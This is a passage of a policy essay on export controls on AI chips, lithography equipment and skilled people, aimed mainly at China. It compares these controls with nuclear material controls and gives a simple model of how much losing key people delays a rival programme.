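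They published this in February 2024, and events since then support what they say about concentration. In the summer of 2026, China's most advanced production was still at 7 nanometres, and the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen had not yet printed a pattern on a wafer. No control on people has held China back as visibly as the controls on equipment have. But denying a country access works less well for older equipment, which Chinese fabs stockpiled and the Shenzhen laboratory bought second-hand.

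The American controls have not kept China from building leading models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 27 months after the United States began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips. That does not prove the controls useless, because nobody knows how much more Chinese companies would have done with all the chips they wanted. But it does mean that a shortage of chips is less of a barrier than a lack of plutonium, which makes a plutonium bomb impossible.

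One reason is that AI has no equivalent of the fixed amount of material a bomb needs. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take 1,250 three years later. A limit on chips that kept a rival from a given ability this year would eventually stop working unless it were repeatedly tightened.

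Sastry and colleagues themselves identify a more serious difference, which is that publishing a model's weights gives readers a working model, whereas publishing a bomb design does not give them a bomb. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Moonshot and Alibaba have since published the weights of several models, so trained models now cross the same border as the controlled chips, but without a licence. A rival may not need the weights if it can use a model that runs on somebody else's chips, as DeepSeek and Moonshot may have done with Claude.

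Compute is therefore easier to control than AI talent but harder to deny completely than fissile material. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on it may influence "not whether but *when*" a country gets an ability, and that others should use the time to prepare. Dennis said much the same about weapons skill. Unlike a limit on enriched uranium, a limit on chips will also limit a rival's supply of skilled labour if AI models come to do more of the research.

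### When losing people delays a rival most

The delay depends on how long the rival needs to replace the people and how much slack their task has. Suppose work on the task stops completely until equally good replacements arrive after *R* months, and that the task has *S* months of slack. The programme then finishes late by

*R* − *S* months, or not at all if *S* is larger.

This is close to an upper limit, because work rarely stops completely and a rival can speed up other tasks. In the earlier example of 30 bomb designers, *S* was 36 months, so even losing all of them would have caused no delay if they were replaced within three years. Riehl's group was very valuable because the Soviet Union was waiting for uranium metal and had almost no slack.

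*R* is longest when few people anywhere have the skill, no school teaches it and no machine can replace it. This is a reason to act while a technology is new, although that is also when a government is least likely to know which people to keep. A country with good universities, such as Iran, can shorten *R*.

People matter most at the beginning, when a few of them may have to convince a government that the weapon is possible, and again if the material is ready before the design, as may have been the case in Iran in June 2025. In the years between, when a country is building plants, its designers usually have time to spare, and losing the engineers who run the plants would set it back most.

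Denying access works better against particular people, such as Khan, than against a whole nationality, because a ban on a nationality also keeps at home people who would have gone abroad and stayed there.

Controls on people and equipment can reinforce each other when a machine needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. If the Netherlands withdrew the ASML engineers who service China's lithography machines, *R* would be the time Chinese technicians needed to learn the repairs, and *S* would be how long the machines kept working without ASML's engineers. Chinese fabs have been acquiring independent engineers and spare parts, which shortens *R* and lengthens *S*.
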